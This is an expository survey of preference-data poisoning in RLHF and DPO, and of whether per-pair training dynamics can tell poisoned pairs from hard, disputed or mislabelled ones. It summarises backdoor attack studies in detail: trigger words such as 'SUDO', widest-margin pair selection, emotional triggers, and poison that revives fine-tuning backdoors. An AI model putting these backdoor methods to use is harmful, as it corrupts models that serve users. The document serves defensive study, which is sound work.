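# Telling poisoned preference data from hard but legitimate examples by their training dynamics

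## Preference pairs, poisoning and the record that training leaves

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually tune it on preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Tuning shifts the model towards answers like the chosen ones. The pairs come from crowdworkers, public downloads and other models, so an outsider can sometimes supply a few. An outsider poisons the data by inserting or relabelling pairs to change what the model learns. The aim is often a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a code word.

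We might be able to find poisoned pairs by looking at how the model learned them. Training produces numbers for every pair, chiefly its loss, which measures how badly the model's current ranking fits the label. A pair that contradicts the rest of the data might keep a high loss for a long time, or its loss might drop unusually early. But models also learn many legitimate pairs slowly or erratically because those pairs are difficult, so it is unclear whether these numbers can distinguish them from poisoned pairs.

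### Where pairs come from

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which a model already tuned on example answers writes two answers to a prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. Real datasets often fall short of this. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) takes its pairs from Reddit and uses upvotes and downvotes in place of a labeller's choice. In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, the same person wrote each prompt and ranked the answers to it.

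Newer preference sets may involve no comparison of answers. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models, the developers built 200,000 pairs by taking the chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion, relying on the gap in size to make the label right. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses a public dataset made by the same recipe. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the video company Bilibili, describes over 100,000 pairs made by several methods. A scoring model ranked some, people wrote and labelled others by hand, and in others the chosen answer was the model's own refusal of an unsafe request.

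### From a pair to a loss

The older use of these pairs is to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Write $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The margin of the pair is the difference of their scores,

$$m = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts the margin $m$ into the probability that the chosen answer is preferred, $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. The loss for one pair, which training minimises, is the negative logarithm of that probability, $-\log \sigma(m)$.

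| Margin | Probability that the chosen answer wins | Loss | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a 50/50 guess. Swapping the two labels turns $m$ into $-m$ and raises the loss by $m$, so the 0.13 in the first row becomes the 2.13 in the last. The final column gives the size of the loss's slope, $\sigma(-m)$, which determines how strongly the pair affects the score difference at the next step. Pairs that the model ranks against their label have the strongest effect, which is useful when the label is right but also gives a bad label more influence.

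Once the reward model exists, its scores steer the language model through reinforcement learning. The whole procedure goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model and computes the margin from the language model's own probabilities:

$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x), \qquad m = \beta\,\bigl(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\bigr).$$

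Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer relative to that copy, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. The loss is again $-\log\sigma(m)$.

In the usual set-up, the model starts out identical to the reference, so every pair, poisoned or not, begins with a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69. A DPO loss of 2.13 therefore means that training has since moved the model against that pair's label. The margin can grow even while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. Its scale also depends on $\beta$, so a threshold that suits one run may be meaningless in another. With the value of 0.1 that Li and colleagues used, a margin of 2 requires a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios, whereas with the 5.0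 listed for *Instella-MoE* it requires only 0.4.

### Four kinds of pair with a high loss

A high loss means only that the model and the label disagree, which can happen in at least four ways. The examples below are invented.

A preference pair can be hard but legitimate. Suppose a user asks for a proof that the square root of 3 is irrational. Both answers are a page long, but one assumes the conclusion in its seventh line. The labeller notices and marks the other answer as chosen. The label is right, but the model cannot yet distinguish the two proofs, and the margin may well go negative if the faulty one is more fluent.

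*Disputed* pairs are those on which labellers disagree though none has made an error. Suppose a user wants a condolence note for a colleague, one answer is two plain sentences and the other is a warm paragraph, and half of all labellers would choose each. If many such pairs split evenly, the best a model can do without memorising them is to give each answer a probability of one half, which keeps the loss at 0.69 however long training lasts. A poison detector should group these pairs with the hard legitimate ones, since deleting them removes honest data.

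Some pairs are *accidentally mislabelled*. For example, a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level in Fahrenheit, one answer gives 212 and the other 100, and a tired labeller picks 100.

In one example of a poisoned pair, a request for help forging a prescription ends with the meaningless word "velmora". One answer refuses and the other complies. The attacker marks the compliant answer as chosen.

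If an attacker had swapped the labels on the boiling-point pair, the result would be byte-for-byte identical to the accidental swap, and its loss under any given model would be the same. Telling them apart therefore requires looking at the other pairs. Accidental errors tend to be scattered, whereas an attacker needs many pairs that push the model in the same direction.

Disputed pairs are common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several human labels per pair and found real disagreement in 39% of one and 24% of the other. Factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt contributed to more than three quarters of the disagreements; outright errors in the answers were a much smaller cause. Reward models trained on these data gave disputed pairs margins about as wide as those for pairs where the labellers agreed. A disputed pair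 can therefore have a low or a high loss, depending on whose label was recorded. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large joint effort by human and machine labellers, acknowledges that some preferences remain ill-defined even under a structured protocol.

The rate of accidental errors is harder to measure. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels at odds with a trained classifier's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 6% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. No one confirmed that the flagged labels were errors. Such a tool cannot distinguish mistaken labels from labels that people disagree about, and the flagged samples in HH-RLHF and SHP probably include many of both.

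Some methods sort preference pairs by margin during training. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) standardises the DPO margin and treats a strongly positive value as a sign of a clean label, a strongly negative value as a sign of a swapped label, and a value near zero as a sign of a tie. It has no category for poisoned pairs, or for correctly labelled pairs that the model still gets badly wrong. It would treat the proof example above as swapped because its margin is negative, and would push the model towards the faulty proof.

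Poisoned pairs also don't always keep a high loss. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) planted pairs that favoured answers praising or disparaging a named company or group. On fresh pairs of the same kind, reward models trained on the poisoned data ranked the attacker's answer first 91% of the time for HH-RLHF and 95% for SHP, against roughly 72% accuracy on honest pairs. A reward model trained on clean HH-RLHF data ranked the attacker's answer first only 58% of the time. In that dataset, then, the poisoned pairs were difficult for a clean model but easy for a poisoned one, which is a reason to look at how the loss changes during training as well as its final value.

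### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker in this literature controls only the labels and can swap chosen and rejected in pairs that others wrote. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), which concerns image classifiers, gives two common situations in which a third party supplies labels without touching the data: crowdsourced annotation, and distillation, in which one model learns from labels that another produces.

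For DPO, the effect of such a swap is simple, at least when the model is log-linear, so that each margin is a weighted sum of fixed features. Let $v$ be the feature difference between the two answers, scaled by $\beta$. The pair contributes $-\sigma(-m)\,v$ to the gradient with the original label and $+\sigma(m)\,v$ with the swapped label. Since $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$, the swap shifts the gradient by exactly $v$ at any point in training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) bases its attack on this fact, which lets the attacker calculate each flip's contribution in advance and choose a set that adds up to the desired shift. In neural networks, the shift generally changes as the parameters change.

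*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the same quantity for defence. It scores each pair by the length of its feature-difference vector and removes the pairs with the largest scores. Flipping a label only reverses the vector's sign, so the score doesn't change. The score measures how much harm a flip could do, but it can't be used to tell whether anyone flipped the label.

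A stronger attacker writes whole pairs. Baumgärtner and colleagues did this without a trigger, using a language model to write fluent answers close in wording and meaning to the honest ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) combines whole pairs with a trigger that is a topic instead of a code word. When a prompt concerns AI, the chosen answer is hostile to AI and the rejected one gives similar information without the hostility. After one epoch (one pass through the data) of DPO with 10% poisoned pairs, both models tested ranked nearly all of those pairs as the attacker intended, but the hostile stance appeared in their own answers less reliably than those rankings would suggest. One proposed explanation is that DPO rewards the gap between two answers and does not directly make the poisoned answer likely. A low loss on a poisoned pair is thus weak evidence that the attack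 worked.

The malicious annotator in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) falls between these two. This attacker writes harmful prompts that end in a trigger word and marks the more harmful of two answers as chosen, but can't write the answers, which the model generates. How many pairs each kind of attacker needs is a question for the attack experiments.

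### One pair's trajectory and the average curve

A useful training record is a table with one row for each pair and one column for each checkpoint (a saved state of the model). Each cell holds the pair's margin at that checkpoint, which determines both the loss and the ranking. A fuller record also keeps the log-probabilities of the two answers separately, and perhaps the size of the pair's gradient. The losses along a row form the pair's trajectory, and measures such as the forgetting event, where the model ranks the pair correctly at one checkpoint and wrongly at the next, summarize that trajectory.

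Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, kept such a record for a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The record holds each tracked example's loss at 39 checkpoints over five epochs. Each example had 100 human labels, so Steele could tell which examples people dispute. The average loss on disputed examples rose during training with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, but fell when Steele trained all the weights. The data and labels were the same in both cases, so a loss trajectory reflects the training method as well as the example.

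Preference tuning seldom leaves a record like this by default. The *Olmo 3* run and those of Li and colleagues lasted a single epoch, and the *Instella-MoE* run stopped after three quarters of one. Each pair is therefore seen at most once, and the log holds at most one loss for it, recorded when its turn came. Recovering trajectories means running the saved checkpoints over the whole dataset. For 200,000 pairs and 39 checkpoints, that is 7.8 million evaluations, though each takes less compute than a training step.

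Developers do watch the average loss of the run, but it hides nearly everything of interest here. Suppose 1% of pairs are poisoned and have an average loss of 2.13, while the honest ones average 0.40. The overall average is 0.417. If the model then learns every poisoned pair and their loss drops to 0.13, the overall average falls by only 0.02, which is easily lost in the noise between batches. The average can also change smoothly when individual losses do not. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the losses of individual tokens (words or pieces of words) during pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. They found that the smooth overall decline was made up of sharp drops in the losses of individual tokens, each at its own time. Their result does not cover preference pairs, but it shows that a smooth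 average can reveal little about how any single item is learned.

Average accuracy is no better for detecting corrupted labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped 30% of the labels at random in four preference datasets, and their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy. The models did become less confident, with predicted probabilities moving closer to one half. Random label noise therefore also shrinks the margins of correctly labelled pairs, making them look harder than they are.

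### Why rarity matters

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned pairs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest pairs that it flags. These rates alone don't give the chance that a flagged pair is poisoned, because that also depends on what share of all pairs are poisoned.

If 1,000 of 100,000 preference pairs are poisoned, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% flags 900 poisoned pairs and 9,900 legitimate ones, so about 8% of its flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. At 10% poison, the share in the *BenchDoor* experiment, half of the original detector's flags would be correct. A test on heavily poisoned data can therefore make a method look useful when it would be close to useless at 1%.

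If the detector works from training dynamics, its false alarms will mostly be the honest pairs with unusual trajectories, which are the proofs, the condolence notes and the slips. Deleting all 10,800 flagged pairs would remove most of the poison, but it would also remove 9,900 honest pairs, probably including many of those the model still had most to learn from.

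## Attack experiments: how little poisoned preference data is enough

A few hundred poisoned pairs among some 42,000 are enough to corrupt a reward model. Changing what the language model writes usually takes more, and the amount depends on the training method, the model and the pairs the attacker picks. In all the experiments below, the researchers poisoned the data themselves, mostly using copies of public datasets. The results therefore show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone has done it.

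### Reward models are easier to corrupt than language models

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr simulated their malicious annotator on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which has about 42,500 pairs. They took pairs at random, added the word "SUDO" to the end of each prompt and swapped the labels. They then trained Meta's open LLaMA-2 models as reward models and tested them on about 2,200 fresh pairs with and without the trigger. The table gives their results for the model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is how often the reward model scored the harmless answer higher.

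| Share of pairs poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A model that reversed every judgement whenever the trigger appeared would fall from 73% to 27%. At 5% poison the reversal is therefore nearly complete, and 212 pairs already produce about two thirds of it. The margins are consistent with this, because as the poisoning rate rose, the pairs on which the model most strongly favoured the harmless answer became the ones on which it most strongly favoured the harmful answer when the trigger was present. The reward model seems to learn one distinction between harmful and harmless answers and to reverse it after "SUDO". If so, a poisoned pair requires little new learning, so the model might learn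 it quickly. But these accuracies were measured on finished models, so we can't tell from them when in training the reversal began.

The language model was harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the language model writes new answers, which the attacker can't control, and the reward model scores them. The backdoor reached the final model when about 5% of the data was poisoned, or some 2,100 pairs. Poisoning 3% was enough only if PPO ran for two epochs instead of one, or if all the poisoned prompts concerned murder, though the murder backdoor spread little to other topics. Increasing the model's size from 7 to 13 billion parameters made no difference. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF resists small amounts of poisoned data because it already tolerates frequent disagreement among annotators.

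Later work suggests that 5% is not a general threshold. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) put the "SUDO" trigger only on violent prompts and poisoned 1% of the data. After PPO, their two models gave harmful answers to about 62% of violent prompts with the trigger, compared with 23% to 24% of normal prompts. This attack may have needed less poison because it resembles the murder-only one, but they also used different models and judged harm differently.

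### Fluent pairs without a trigger

In 2024, Baumgärtner and colleagues tested an attack that used no trigger. They chose six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, and tried to make the model praise or disparage each. For each target and sentiment, they added 2,000 pairs to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (4.6% of its size) and 3,500 to SHP (1%). In at least half of these pairs, the chosen answer mentioned the target in the wanted tone, and the rejected answer was one that people had already rejected. The remaining pairs trained the reward model to score mentions in the opposite tone lower. Without these remaining pairs, the reward models ranked almost any mention of the target first, favourable or not.

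The reward models, built on Google's Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters, ranked 91% to 95% of fresh poisoned pairs as the attacker wanted but only about 72% of honest pairs correctly. These figures are final accuracies after one epoch, so they don't show whether the models learned the poison faster than the honest data. A reward model that learned the attacker's rule in the first hundred steps and one that learned it near the end could both finish at 91%. The test pairs were also new to the models, so the figures measure how well the rule carries over to other pairs, not how the loss on the planted pairs changed during training.

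The poisoned pairs were easy partly for reasons unrelated to poisoning. A reward model trained on clean SHP data ranked the attacker's answer first 80% of the time, but ranked honest pairs correctly only 73% of the time. This is probably because the attacker's answers came from PaLM 2, a Google language model, and were paired with unpopular Reddit comments. On HH-RLHF, the longer answer was labeled as better in 73% of the poisoned pairs but only 59% of the honest ones. A detector that flagged easy pairs would therefore also flag honest pairs in which the better answer is longer or more polished.

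Baumgärtner and colleagues compared the attacker's answer with the answer that people had originally chosen. This pairing never occurred in training, so it isolates the effect of the poison better. On HH-RLHF, the clean reward model scored the attacker's answer higher 22% of the time, while the poisoned models did so 88% of the time.

The researchers used best-of-N sampling to pass the preference on to an 11-billion-parameter language model. The language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the language model trained on the picks. The attack counted as successful if at least 10% of the top-ranked answers mentioned the target in the wanted tone and that share was rising. After three rounds, it had succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. On HH-RLHF, each of the six praised targets appeared in at least 95% of the top-ranked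 answers, which any user would notice.

The attacker's answers were also in the data for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which the language model imitates example answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore tested the effect of taking the reward model's data from a separate, clean source. They had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language models' answers. After fine-tuning and after the first round, it chose few answers that mentioned the target. It chose many only once most of the answers mentioned it. They therefore recommend taking the two datasets from different sources. The test is only an approximation, because the language models were never trained on the clean reward model's choices. It probably understates the benefit, since a language model trained on those choices would have mentioned the target less and less.

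### Choosing which pairs to poison

An attacker who picks pairs carefully may need fewer of them. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this for DPO on the same harmlessness data. The attacker trains a clean DPO model and ranks all pairs by margin, then takes the pairs with the widest margins, adds a trigger to their prompts and swaps their labels. Under the clean model, the swap gives these pairs the highest losses in the dataset and therefore the most weight in the DPO update.

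GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers to prompts with the trigger from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

| Share of pairs poisoned | How the attacker picked them | After 2 epochs | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | at random | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| 0.5% | widest margins | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 4% | at random | 2.45 | 3.43 |
| 4% | widest margins | 4.18 | 4.24 |

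Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that 0.5% is enough for DPO. The results in the final column support this, since 212 well-chosen pairs did as much harm as eight times as many random pairs. But the same 212 pairs had almost no effect after two epochs, so an attacker would probably need more than 0.5% against a single-epoch run like the one for *Olmo 3*.

The attacker also needs a good copy of the model under attack. The widest-margin pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral and Gemma, the other two models in the study. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs. The trigger matters even more than the selection. Without one, the attacker had to swap about 25% of all labels, even when picking the best pairs. This is probably because a trigger lets the model fit both the poisoned and the honest pairs, whereas swapped labels without a trigger contradict similar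 honest pairs.

Attackers can also select pairs that make the poison look ordinary. *UltraFeedback*, a public preference dataset, has separate ratings of each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs whose answers were about equally good overall but far apart on one of these ratings. They marked the answer with the worse rating as chosen and added the trigger "What do you think?" to the prompt. In one example, the user wants a summary of a hypothetical book called "Venetian Blinds". The answer that the attacker marks as chosen invents a plot, while the other begins by pointing out that no such book exists. Both answers have 13 points overall, but the invented plot has 1 point for honesty and the other answer has 5.

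Many honest labellers would do the same, since the user asked for a hypothetical book. Apart from the trigger, this poisoned pair is a disputed pair, and a reviewer would see nothing wrong with its label. When such pairs made up 5% of the data, the trigger lowered the helpfulness score by 21 to 58 points across 22 models, most of which scored between 50 and 65 when clean. Honesty fell by at most 12 points.

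### One poisoning rate, very different effects

Fu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini work a name such as "Tesla" or "Trump" into the chosen answers of 3% of the HH-RLHF pairs, again with "What do you think?" as the trigger, and ran DPO for one epoch. They measured how much more often the name appeared after the trigger than in a clean model's answers. Averaged over four names, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. It also varied by name within one model, with Llama-3-8B showing an increase of 86 points for "Trump" but 6 for "Tesla". Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. Extra training didn't always help the attacker, since five epochs raised the frequency of the names in Yi-1.5-9B by less than 10 points.

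The wording of the trigger made an even larger difference. In Llama-3-8B, the increase for "Tesla" was 6 points with the trigger "What do you think?", 7 with "please" and 97 with "SUDO". Triggers that were out of place in the text tended to work best, but they are also the easiest to notice, so an attacker who wants an inconspicuous trigger may have to plant more pairs.

For three of the models, Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a formula. For "Tesla" in Llama-3-8B it is

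$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that contain the name, $r$ is the share of poisoned pairs and the logarithm is natural. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies $f$ by about 4.2. With no poison the formula gives 0.06% of answers, with 1% poison it gives 0.25%, and with 3% it gives 4.5%, close to the 5.7% that the researchers measured.

They infer from this relation that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. For this example the formula implies nearly the opposite, because the first percentage point of poison adds only one mention in about 500 answers. The formula is also only rough. For "Tesla" in Qwen-1.5-14B it predicts 6% at a poisoning rate of 3%, but the main experiment found 65%. For "Trump" in Llama-3-8B it predicts more than 100%. These results don't support a single safe poisoning rate for all models.

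### Triggers made of ordinary language

A fixed trigger gives the defender a repeated string to search for. Dutta and colleagues used anger as the trigger instead. They had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry sentences about subjects such as sport, work and family. They converted each sentence into a vector, reduced the vectors to ten dimensions, clustered them and kept the sentence nearest the centre of each cluster. They then appended these sentences to violent requests and swapped the preference labels. This was meant to make the model comply with a violent request whenever the user sounds angry, whatever the exact words.

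When 1% of the preference data was poisoned using 100 different angry sentences, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests accompanied by angry sentences that were not in its training data. A model poisoned only with "SUDO" did so for 48% of such requests, so the angry sentences in training explain only part of the 72%. About 24% of normal prompts also got harmful answers. With 10% of the data poisoned, Dutta and colleagues used 2,000 sentences, each appearing only two to four times. These sentences raised the perplexity of the prompts by 2.7%, compared with 59% for "SUDO". Perplexity measures how improbable the wording is to a language model.

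Fu and colleagues found that a backdoor can also extend beyond its original trigger. In one experiment, the poisoned prompts ended with a line giving the current year as 2024 or 2025, while the clean ones gave 2022 or 2023. The backdoor also worked for 2026 and 2027. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was 63 for the earlier years and between 27 and 32 from 2024 onwards. Removing the exact trigger strings from users' prompts would therefore not have disabled the backdoor.

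### Votes from ordinary users

So far the attacker has been an annotator or a data supplier. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers a chatbot user who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The user asks the model to flip a coin and say one sentence for heads and another for tails. One of the sentences is false, for example that an animal called a "wag" lives in the African jungle. The user upvotes the answer whenever it contains the false sentence. If the developer later trains on these votes, the model may repeat the claim to other people.

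Hillel and colleagues simulated such votes and mixed them with ordinary feedback. They mostly used Zephyr-7B and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model chose the false statement about wags in 51% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. Adding the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt raised this to 65%.

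The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False facts and false financial news didn't carry over to open questions even with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000. With 5,000 among 10,000, they appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception. After 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's solutions switched off a security check that protects web connections. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to overwrite what it knows. Under DPO, the false statement gained only 11% in multiple choice and appeared in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, but the numbers are far smaller.

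Hillel and colleagues also argue that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. In the multiple-choice test on financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. Rando and Tramèr leaned toward the view that the share matters more. In their PPO runs, two epochs at 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one epoch at 5%, although the two-epoch run included more poisoned prompts in total. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because repeating the same prompts is different from adding new ones. If Hillel and colleagues are right, adding honest data gives a developer little protection and makes the poison rarer, and so harder to find.

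### Poison at two training stages

Most of these studies test attacks on the preference data alone. Fu and colleagues found that fine-tuning was the more vulnerable stage in their study. When they planted the names in the fine-tuning data instead, the average increase for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, rose from 4 to 86 points. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how poison at the two stages combines. They tested Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using the same trigger sentence at both stages: "I need an honest answer, no games."

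The fine-tuning data contained 4,500 examples of the model refusing a harmful request. Replacing 90 of these refusals (2%) with harmful answers was enough to produce an attack success rate above 90%. Training on clean preference data afterwards, by DPO or PPO, brought the rate to nearly zero, so a developer who tested the model then would conclude that the backdoor was gone.

The backdoor came back easily when the preference data was also poisoned. In the smallest Qwen3 model, DPO poison alone reached 100% success only when it made up 2% of the pairs. After 0.5% of the refusals had been poisoned (about 22 examples), poisoning 1% of the DPO pairs or less was enough for nearly 100%. The contrast was greater with PPO. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs had no meaningful effect alone, but it revived a backdoor that fine-tuning had planted. Rando and Tramèr also had poison in their fine-tuning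 data, although they state that their attack works without it. The difference between the models may explain why that claim disagrees with the PPO result here.

Sanderson and colleagues also compared two attacks that they treat as using the same amount of poisoned data. An attacker who poisoned 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the DPO pairs reached a high success rate in fewer steps than one who poisoned 1.5% of the DPO pairs. The first attacker also planted fewer examples in total, because there are far fewer refusals than pairs, so the advantage is larger than it looks.

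A backdoor already planted during fine-tuning complicates any detector based on training dynamics. The poisoned pairs then only have to revive it, so their loss probably falls sooner than it would in a model with a clean history. A pair's trajectory would therefore depend partly on older data, which the team running the preference stage may never have seen.

### What a detector has to work with

Accuracy on unpoisoned pairs does not reveal the poisoning. It stayed between 74% and 77% in Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models of both sizes, even with 10% of the data poisoned, and between 71% and 73% in those of Baumgärtner and colleagues. A test reveals a triggered backdoor only if it includes the trigger or something close to it.

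Reading the pairs doesn't help much either, because harmful prompts belong in safety data and many of the poisoned answers are fluent. Baumgärtner and colleagues call their pairs difficult to detect, but they base this mainly on how similar the planted answers are to the originals in meaning and wording. On HH-RLHF, however, the distribution of words in the planted answers differed from that in the chosen answers by 0.27 (symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence), whereas chosen and rejected answers differed by 0.15. The repeated name is probably one cause. Pairs that look normal one at a time can therefore still stand out as a group, at least when they all promote the same thing. The angry sentences of Dutta and colleagues were harder to isolate. Three existing filters, which flag odd words or unusual internal activations, reduced the attack's success on new sentences from 76% to between 71%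 and 75%.

Each pair's loss is another possible clue. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured it on a Mistral model after training with 5% poison. The highest-loss tenth of the pairs contained little of the poison, while the lowest-loss tenth contained about 60% of the poisoned pairs that the attacker had picked for their wide margins. Those pairs had contradicted a clean model the most, but the poisoned model fit them unusually well. The same filter largely missed poison that the attacker had picked at random.

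Even where the filter worked, about 70% of the pairs it would have removed were unpoisoned. If 0.5% of the pairs were poisoned, the level at which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider DPO vulnerable, and the filter caught the same proportion of them, 97% of the pairs it removed would be unpoisoned.

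## Studies of ordinary data: forgetting, hard examples and wrong labels

Researchers were already sorting training examples by how a model learns them before anyone tried this on poisoned preference data. Between 2018 and 2022 they developed the scores that poison detectors later used, mostly on image classifiers and with no attacker involved. They wanted to know whether an example is hard to learn because its label is wrong or because it is rare or complex. A poison detector built on the same scores will also confuse these causes wherever the scores fail to separate them.

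A classifier assigns each input to one of several classes. A preference pair is like an example with two classes, since the model has to pick one of two answers. Most of the scores used for classifiers therefore also work for preference pairs, with small changes.

### Three scores from one trajectory

The crudest score counts forgetting events. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) checked the model's prediction each time an example came up in a batch and counted one event whenever it had gone from right to wrong. The count is a lower bound, because a model can forget an example and relearn it between two appearances. An example the model never gets right has no forgetting events, so Toneva and colleagues ranked such examples as if the model had forgotten them infinitely often.

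Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, used the probability $p_e$ that the model gives to the recorded label at the end of epoch $e$. Over $E$ epochs, its mean is the example's confidence and its standard deviation is the example's variability:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\hat\mu)^2}.$$

Plotting confidence against variability gives a map of the dataset. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability. Swayamdipta and colleagues call examples with low confidence and low variability "hard-to-learn" and those with high variability "ambiguous".

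The area under the margin (AUM) comes from Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*. In a classifier, the margin is the raw score of the labelled class minus the highest score of any other class. AUM is its average over $T$ epochs:

$$\text{AUM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t.$$

Suppose a photo of a bird has the label "dog". Training on the photo pushes the model towards "dog", while training on correctly labelled birds pushes it back towards "bird", so the photo's margin stays low until the model memorises it. The margin is averaged over training because the margins of a correctly labelled and a wrongly labelled example can cross several times. For a preference pair, $m_t$ is the pair's margin at checkpoint $t$.

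The table shows scores for two invented preference pairs, computed with $\sigma(m)$ as the probability of the recorded label. This probability fluctuates for pair A, as it might for the two proofs about the square root of 3. The model ranks pair B against the recorded label until the last checkpoint.

| Pair | Margins at five checkpoints | Forgetting events | Confidence | Variability | AUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
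| A | −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.4 |
| B | −2, −2, −2, −2, 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.30 | −1.2 |

Pair A looks more suspicious when judged by forgetting events, but pair B does when judged by confidence and AUM. Pair B could have a wrong label that the model eventually memorised, or it could be a correctly labelled pair unlike any other in the data.

### Artificial errors and real ones

Toneva and colleagues tested whether forgetting reveals wrong labels by randomly changing 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The images forgotten most often were mislabelled, and the model forgot every mislabelled image at least once or never learned it. But it also forgot many correctly labelled images. With the original labels, only 31% of the images were never forgotten across five training runs, so a single forgetting event is weak evidence of a wrong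 label.

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on WinoGrande, about 40,000 questions that ask which of two nouns fills a blank. After they flipped 1% of the labels and retrained, a simple classifier separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly using confidence alone. With variability alone, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 70%. However, they had flipped only easy examples, to avoid picking any that were already mislabelled, and a wrong label is easiest to detect on an easy example.

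The same classifier did less well on the datasets' original labels. It flagged 31 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of the 500,000 in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. In SNLI, 76% of the flagged examples and 4% of the unflagged ones were mislabelled or ambiguous. In WinoGrande, the figures were 67% and 13%.

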